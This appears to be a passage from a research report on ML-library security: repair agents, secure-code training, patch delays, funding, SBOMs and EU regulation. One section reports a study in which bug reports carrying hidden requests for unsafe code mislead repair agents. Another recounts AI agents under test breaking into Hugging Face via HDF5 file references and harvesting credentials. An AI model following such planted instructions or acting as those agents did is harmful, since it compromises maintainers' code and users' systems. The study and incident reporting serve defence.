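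There is little evidence about how well these methods work on machine-learning libraries. Bui and colleagues note that Vul4Py covers compiled extensions and model storage unevenly, although the project with the most vulnerabilities in it, seven, is picklescan, a scanner for dangerous pickle files. The most direct test, from 2024, was small and used a model that is now several generations old.

Harzevili and colleagues collected 527 faulty or missing checks that developers of PyTorch and TensorFlow had fixed by the end of 2023. In 320 cases, the check was missing. Many were ordinary bugs, and some only produced a confusing error message. The researchers built a tool called TensorGuard, which searches 1.3 million past code changes for a similar one and uses GPT-3.5 to write a patch.

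TensorGuard wrote 90 patches for newer bugs, from the first seven months of 2024, and 10 were correct. AutoCodeRover, a general repair agent, wrote 32, and three were correct. The researchers read the patches and accepted only those that did the same thing as the developers' fix, so they may have rejected some that would have worked. However, both tools received an explanation of the bug drawn from a developer's commit message, which is more information than many bug reports contain.

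In one case, TensorGuard failed to fix an integer overflow in TensorFlow. The code compared two numbers, one of which could become too large for 32 bits. A correct patch had to convert the other number before the comparison, but TensorGuard converted the one that could become too large. Its patch looked like a typical overflow fix but left the flaw in place. Current models would probably do better than GPT-3.5, but the high scores on PatchEval and SEC-bench aren't enough to tell how much better.

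These libraries also make it harder to test whether a patch preserves intended behaviour. Computers round the results of arithmetic, so the order of operations matters. In Python, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A patch that reorders a sum can therefore change the last digits without being wrong. Tests usually allow for this with a tolerance, such as

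|new result − old result| ≤ 10^−8 + 10^−5 × |old result|

If the old result is 1,000, the new one can differ by about 0.01 and still pass the test. The test also passes if the correct answer is 10^−9 and a faulty patch returns 0. Tightening the tolerance would catch that mistake but might reject correct patches elsewhere.

Hardware also makes repair harder. Of the 221 PyTorch fixes in the collection, 52 concerned a device, for example whether a GPU was available or which version it was. Adding a bounds check to the CPU version of a function can leave the same flaw in the GPU version. Putting the check in code that both versions share is safer where possible. Diffusers' maintainers similarly moved their check to the point that every loading route goes through.

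Agents that test each revision use a lot of machine time on machine-learning frameworks. If rebuilding a framework and running its tests takes an hour on each of three kinds of hardware, an agent that tries ten patches uses 30 machine-hours on one flaw. It could test every patch on a CPU and then test only the ones that pass on GPUs, but it might discover late that none of them works there.

A security patch can break compatibility with old model files. The patch for the tar-format bypass of PyTorch's weights-only setting, for example, had to change a test that required a tar-format file to load. An agent told to keep every existing test passing could not have fixed the vulnerability. The agents in Vul4Py were not allowed to change tests, which is a sensible rule because an agent could otherwise delete a test that its patch fails. A person therefore has to decide which old behaviour users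 can do without before an agent starts the repair.

### Training models to write safer code

Some researchers try to avoid the need for repairs by training models to write secure code in the first place. They often use reinforcement learning, in which a model writes many programs, another program gives each a reward, and training makes highly rewarded code more likely. Sijwali and Saha (2026), in *SecureCodeRL*, combine two rewards:

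reward = α × (how well the code works) + β × (how secure it appears)

The weights α and β matter because a program that does nothing can easily be secure. If both weights are 0.5 and each part runs from 0 to 1, an empty program with no security alerts earns 0.5, the same as a working program that scores zero for security. Sijwali and Saha reduce this problem by giving partial credit for code that has valid syntax, runs without an error or produces some output. In their small pilot, Bandit raised no alerts on the generated code, but only 5% of the programs passed at least one test. *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model* (2026) reports a similar problem more widely, with many security-tuned models scoring below their untuned versions when the code also has to work.

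The Indiana group has applied reinforcement learning specifically to AI code. Kathikar, Lazarine and others presented *Generating Secure Artificial Intelligence Model Source Code* at an IEEE security workshop in May 2025. The five-page paper is about writing new code, so it does not supply the missing evidence on repairing existing libraries. Such training also depends on which flaws the reward can detect. Rule-based scanners missed nearly all the known bugs in machine-learning libraries, so a model rewarded for passing a scanner could receive the full reward and still omit a shape check.

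### Bug reports that mislead an agent

A patch can pass all three tests for the reported flaw and still introduce another flaw. An automated repair agent takes its instructions from a bug report, which in an open-source project may come from a stranger.

*Adversarial Testing of Automated Program Repair Agents for Security Vulnerabilities* (Trad, Chen and colleagues, September 2026) measured this risk. A language model wrote five misleading versions of each of 150 real bug reports. Every version described the real bug but also asked for extra code that would introduce a weakness, such as unsafe deserialization, and presented that code as routine maintenance. The researchers gave the 750 reports to the same agent with three different models. On average, 51.7% of the attempts produced a patch that fixed the bug, passed the project's tests and contained the weakness. The tests offered little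 protection because they checked only the program's expected behaviour, not whether the patch added anything unwanted.

That rate is higher than an attacker should expect from a first attempt, because the researchers kept only reports that had already misled another agent. The added code also took its dangerous input from a setting on the machine where it ran, so an attacker would need to control that setting. The result is still a strong argument against accepting an agent's patch only because the tests pass.

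The researchers then tried to detect the attacks at different stages.

| What the detector examined | Detector | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The report | Language model with a list of warning signs | 62.3% |
| The patch | Bandit or Semgrep | 39.4% |
| The patch and the scanners' results | Language model | 55.4% |
| The report, the patch and the scanners' results | Language model | 65.9% |

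Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best with all three kinds of information, at 75.8%. These figures are hard to interpret without knowing how many honest reports the tests included. If the first row covers all 750 misleading reports and the 150 originals, a program that labeled every report misleading would be right 83% of the time.

On the same assumption, Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy of 66.0% and F1 score of 74.5% on reports alone imply that it caught about 60% of the misleading reports and wrongly flagged about 2% of the honest ones. A warning from such a detector would therefore deserve attention, but the lack of one would be weak evidence that a report is safe.

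A maintainer can also reject any part of a patch that is not needed to fix the bug. The repair in the shape-check example needs only two comparisons, so an extra function that runs system commands would stand out. Such a function is easier to miss in a longer patch, and the developers' own fixes in Vul4Py changed a median of 65 lines.

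## From a released patch to protected users

Accepting a correct patch fixes the source code, but every machine that runs an older copy is still vulnerable. A project's resilience is its ability to limit the damage from its flaws and recover quickly. For shared software, one can measure resilience by how long each flaw exposes users and how much damage an attacker could do in that time.

### Three intervals

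The exposure runs from the release that introduced the flaw to the day a user installs the fix:

exposure = (report − introduction) + (patch − report) + (installation − patch)

This assumes the finder reports the flaw immediately. For CVE-2026-4372, the configuration flaw in Transformers, the first interval was about six months and the second was at most ten days. The third differs for each user.

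The middle dates cancel out, so the total is the installation date minus the introduction date. They still matter because the daily risk changes from one period to the next. Before the report, only an attacker who finds the flaw independently can use it, but once a fix is public, anyone can see where to look. The table multiplies the number of days in each period by an invented daily chance of attack. The period lengths are close to medians from the studies described below.

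| Interval | Days | Chance of attack per day | Expected attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introduction to report | 1,700 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.017 |
| Report to patch | 25 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.0025 |
| Patch to installation | 150 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.15 |

On these assumptions, the last interval contains 8% of the days and almost nine-tenths of the expected attacks, so halving it would prevent far more attacks than halving the first. But this result depends heavily on the figure in the first row. If AI tools helped attackers find unknown flaws ten times as often, that figure would rise to 0.17, which is higher than the figure in the last row.

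Multiplying each row by the damage one attack could do gives the expected harm. Isolating a model server reduces the harm in all three intervals.

### Measured delays

*An Empirical Study of Vulnerable Package Dependencies in LLM Repositories* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) examined the GitHub repositories of 52 open language models. The researchers found 890 known vulnerabilities in the 482 Python packages that the code used. Half of these had existed for more than 56.2 months before anyone published them, compared with 39 months in an earlier study of Python packages in general.

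The difference may be smaller than it looks. Liu and colleagues count from the first affected version, and vulnerability databases often list every version before the fix as affected. OSV's record for the Transformers flaw does this, so their method would give several years instead of six months. A median of 87.5% of a package's versions were affected, which could mean that the flaws were old or that the databases recorded the first affected version inaccurately.

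When a vulnerability became public before it was fixed, the median wait for a fix was 25 days. It is harder to measure whether users install the fixes. Of the repositories that listed their dependencies in a file, probably about three-quarters listed at least one vulnerable version. (The study reports 75.8% of 30 repositories, which is not a whole number.) Only nine of the 52 repositories had accepted a pull request related to a vulnerability. When maintainers updated a package, half of the updates came within 11 days of a safe version's release.

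The 11-day median leaves out repositories that never updated, so the typical wait across all 52 must be much longer. Some maintainers may also have updated packages without mentioning security, and the researchers' keyword search would miss those updates.

Studies of other software report longer delays. *Tracing Vulnerabilities in Maven* (2025), which covers Java packages, reports that projects took a median of 151 days to adopt a patch that was already available, and 249 days in the rarer cases where the patch was not already available. *Dependency Practices for Vulnerability Mitigation* (2023) reports delays from zero to 2,841 days (nearly eight years).

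A fix can also be in the source code before users can install a version that includes it. *Empirical Analysis of Vulnerabilities Life Cycle in Golang Ecosystem* (2024) examined 974 vulnerabilities in Go packages and found an obvious lag between the fixing commit and the patched release for about one in ten. For 11 of them, the lag was over a year.

### Why upgrades wait

Many machine-learning projects pin their packages, meaning they name an exact version. A line such as "torch==2.5.1" helps other researchers reproduce a result, but it also makes every new machine install PyTorch 2.5.1, which has the flaw in weights-only loading that version 2.6.0 fixed. Changing the line may not be enough. If another package requires a PyTorch version below 2.6, the upgrade will fail until that package changes too.

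GPUs also make updates harder because each PyTorch build for NVIDIA hardware works with a particular version of CUDA, NVIDIA's software for running calculations on GPUs. A newer CUDA version may need a newer driver. On a shared cluster, only the administrators can install drivers, and they have to stop the jobs on each machine first. Compiled add-ons also have to match the PyTorch version, so a one-line security fix can require replacing most of the software on a machine. The studies above don't separate this from other causes of delay, so it is unclear how many days it adds.

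Container images hold frozen copies of their packages. Upgrading a package on the host machine doesn't change the copy in the image, so someone has to rebuild the image and restart every container made from it. *On The Relation Between Outdated Docker Containers, Severity Vulnerabilities and Bugs* (2018) measured "technical lag", the distance between an image and its most up-to-date possible version, in 7,380 images built on Debian Linux. It found that even the newest packages had known vulnerabilities, so rebuilding an image reduces the number of flaws but doesn't eliminate them.

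The third interval may never end for an abandoned fork or for pasted code, such as the message handling that SGLang copied from vLLM, because upgrading the original doesn't change the copy.

Even well-maintained projects have to wait for one another's releases. *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) reports a warning from members of the ACM, a computing society, that each component in a chain needs its own patch and release in turn. If a model library takes 10 days to adopt a framework's fix, a model server another 20, the makers of a container image 15, and a company 30, the company is exposed for 75 days, even though no single step takes more than 30.

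Many teams also delay upgrades on purpose. OpenSSF's *The AI Security Gap Hiding in Software Maintenance* (2026) summarises a Linux Foundation survey of 308 people who work on security in companies and open-source projects. Their most common reason for postponing a fix was the risk of breaking something (28%), followed by lack of time (22%). This caution is reasonable, because anyone who wants a fix also has to accept and test the other changes in the same release. *Lags in the Release, Adoption, and Propagation of npm Vulnerability Fixes* (2019), a study of JavaScript packages, found that up to 85.72% of the commits in a release that fixed a vulnerability were unrelated to the fix.

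In the survey, 83% of practitioners were concerned about the maintenance that frequent updates bring, and 44% felt prepared for it. Among teams with a dedicated role for AI threats, 43% fixed most new alerts right away, compared with 23% of other teams. The role may not be the cause, because an organisation that can afford one probably also has more people to install upgrades. Abby Kearns, who wrote the article, also runs a company that sponsored the research.

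AI coding tools can give a new project outdated dependencies from the start. In a podcast from OpenSSF (2026), Brian Fox of the software company Sonatype said that in the company's tests, models recommended nonexistent package versions 30% of the time. The installer rejects these immediately. Fox points out that an old version is worse, because it installs normally, along with its known flaws.

### More reports than maintainers can judge

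The length of the second interval depends partly on when a maintainer can read the report. The team behind OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, received about nine security reports and enquiries a month in 2025 and now receives up to 70, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI is Finding More Vulnerabilities But Open Source Needs More People*. Of just over 400 vulnerability reports in 12 months, 43 led to a published CVE, but someone still had to read and answer the rest. If each report takes half a day, handling 70 a month would be full-time work for more than one and a half people, not counting the time needed for fixes.

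Maintainers' complaints have changed over the year. In January 2026, the developer of curl ended its paid bug bounty because of the flood of poor AI-generated reports. In Infosecurity Magazine's *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era*, OpenSSF's chief security architect, Christopher Robinson, says maintainers have faced too many genuine findings since the spring, when Anthropic and OpenAI gave selected users access to stronger models. In May, Linus Torvalds, the founder of Linux, called the kernel's private security list "almost entirely unmanageable" because people using the same AI tools kept reporting the same flaws. Private reporting makes the duplication worse because researchers can't see what others have already reported.

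Bad reports are still a problem, however. Google stopped accepting submissions to its reward programme for open-source vulnerabilities on 1 October 2026, after a large increase in invalid and irrelevant ones. TechRadar's *In open source cybersecurity, AI is kind of a problem* says Google will reconsider the decision in early 2027.

One remedy is for the people who run the tools to check the findings before reporting them. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports, which they sent privately to six projects. That is still about 16 reports per project. Attaching a patch to each report would help more, provided that checking the patch takes a maintainer less time than writing one.

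### What the funding pays for

In March 2026 seven organisations, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, gave $12.5 million for open-source security. OpenSSF and Alpha-Omega, a related funding programme, manage the money, which is partly meant to help maintainers process AI-generated reports. In the Linux Foundation's announcement (2026), the kernel developer Greg Kroah-Hartman said that "grant funding alone" would not solve the problem and the practical help OpenSSF could offer also mattered.

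GitHub runs a separate fund that combines money with three weeks of security training. GitHub's *Securing the AI software supply chain* (2026) reports on a session in which 98 maintainers from 67 projects shared $670,000, or $10,000 per project. GitHub presents all 67 projects as part of the "AI stack", but only ten, including pandas and SciPy, are in its group for data science and AI. PyTorch, Transformers and vLLM did not take part.

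By the end, 99% of the projects had turned on GitHub's main security features. SciPy's developers said they had gone from running no security scans to scanning all their code on every commit and release. Across all 138 projects since the fund began, GitHub counts 191 new CVEs and more than 600 leaked passwords and keys that the projects found and dealt with.

These results are encouraging but don't show how much safer users are. Removing a leaked key is a direct improvement, but a new CVE means a project disclosed a flaw, which it might have done without the fund. GitHub gives no figures for similar projects outside the programme, and it doesn't report how quickly participating projects now release fixes or how quickly users install them.

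The next session included more AI-specific projects, such as ONNX and LangChain, which is used to build applications on language models. According to GitHub's *What 50 open source projects taught us about security*, each of the 50 projects receives $6,000 during the training and $2,000 at each of two security checks, after six and 12 months. Paying some of the money later gives maintainers a reason to keep up the work. GitHub's *Investing in the people shaping open source and securing the future together* later announced another $5.5 million for the programme, some of it as credit for Microsoft's cloud services.

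Much larger sums are going into commercial services. IBM and Red Hat have committed $5 billion to Lightwell, 400 times the March grants. One of its services is for companies that pin their packages. Red Hat writes a backport, which is a fix adapted to the customer's exact version, and supplies it as a signed package. This shortens the third interval because the customer doesn't have to accept a new release with unrelated changes.

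Such services may leave other users unprotected. In a similar project called Athena, the security company Chainguard patches flaws privately and gives members the corrected packages before the public learns of the flaws. Meanwhile, everyone else keeps running the vulnerable version, and an attacker who obtained a corrected package could find the flaw by comparing it with the public version. The companies behind both projects say they also work with the original maintainers, so the benefit to the public depends on how soon the maintainers receive the fixes. IBM is giving more than 185 research universities free access to another Lightwell service, a continuous supply of signed packages, which could help people who write research code.

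### Inventories, signatures and defaults

After an advisory appears, a company must first find where it uses the affected package. A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a machine-readable list of a product's components and their versions. The company can search this list for the package, which shortens the third interval. An SBOM helps only if it is complete, and a file copied from vLLM will not normally appear in it. Zorz reports that most open-source applications come without an SBOM. An SBOM also doesn't show whether anyone still maintains a component.

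*Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (2025) explains that ordinary SBOMs also omit most of what is particular to a model, such as its training data and the model it started from. An AI bill of materials (AIBOM) adds this information. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) examined about 97,500 AIBOMs generated from models on Hugging Face. They were valid in form but only moderately complete, and the weakest part was documentation such as a model's intended use and limitations. Those gaps matter little for tracing a software flaw, which depends mainly on the entries for the library, its version and the file format. The study did not check whether the filled-in fields were correct.

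A signature on a release lets a user check that the package came from the holder of a particular key and that nobody has altered it since. A team can therefore install an urgent upgrade automatically with less fear that it is forged. Signing doesn't make the code safer, since a developer can sign a release that contains a flaw.

Safer defaults limit the damage from a flaw that nobody has found yet. For example, other machines could not reach an LMCache server that listened only on localhost. But a new default reaches existing users only when they upgrade, so it too can be delayed in the third interval.

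### The Hugging Face intrusion

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 by agents that OpenAI was testing shows the harm that a risky default can do. One of the agents' first steps used HDF5, a file format for large arrays in which one file can refer to data stored in others. According to Heber (2026), who directs the organisation behind the format, the agents uploaded valid HDF5 files that referred to files on Hugging Face's server. When the company's software opened the uploads, it read those local files and returned their contents. One of the local files held the settings of the running process, where operators often keep passwords.

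HDF5 behaved as documented. A separate flaw in how Hugging Face processed templates let the agents run code. Hugging Face changed how its own software handles outside references in HDF5 files, which protects Hugging Face but no other service that opens HDF5 files from strangers. Heber therefore wants the format to have a mode for untrusted files that rejects outside references by default. A fix in the format is better because it would protect those other services too.

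The intrusion also shows a benefit and a risk of depending on one hub. Hugging Face could fix the vulnerability centrally, so its users had no patch to install, and it advised them only to replace their access tokens and review recent activity. However, the attackers had obtained cloud credentials and spread through several internal clusters over a weekend. If they had altered popular models, users would have downloaded the altered files as usual. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets and says that the company's published packages were clean. According to the security company Elastic, Hugging Face later reported that the only customer content the agents had read was in five datasets of security exercises.

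### The Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, makes some of these practices compulsory for companies that sell software or connected devices in the EU. Since 11 September 2026, makers have had to send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in their product, and a fuller notification within 72 hours. They must send a final report within 14 days of a fix or workaround becoming available. They must also inform their users. These duties cover products already on the market.

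Most other duties start on 11 December 2027. From then on, makers must sell products without known exploitable vulnerabilities and with secure default settings, and must keep an SBOM that covers at least the direct dependencies. They must provide free security updates for at least five years, unless people are likely to use the product for less time. Where technically feasible, they must release security updates separately from new features, which would remove one of the main reasons for putting off an upgrade. A maker that finds a flaw in an open-source component must report it to the maintainers and share any fix it has written.

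The Act has lighter rules for open-source stewards. These are organisations, such as foundations, that give lasting support to open-source software meant for commercial use but are not its makers. The Linux Foundation, which hosts PyTorch, would probably qualify. A steward must have a documented security policy, cooperate with the authorities and report exploited vulnerabilities in software that it helps to develop. These duties also begin on 11 December 2027, because the article that sets them is not among those that apply early. Authorities can't fine stewards for breaking the rules. OpenSSF published guides for maintainers and stewards in the second quarter of 2026.

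Researchers who share code without any commercial purpose have no duties under the Act. If a company copies their code into a product, the company becomes responsible for it, including any flaws that its list of packages doesn't reveal.

The Act also calls for automatic security updates where suitable, with a way for users to turn them off. An operator would have good reason to turn them off on a GPU cluster where the drivers, PyTorch version and compiled add-ons have to match.
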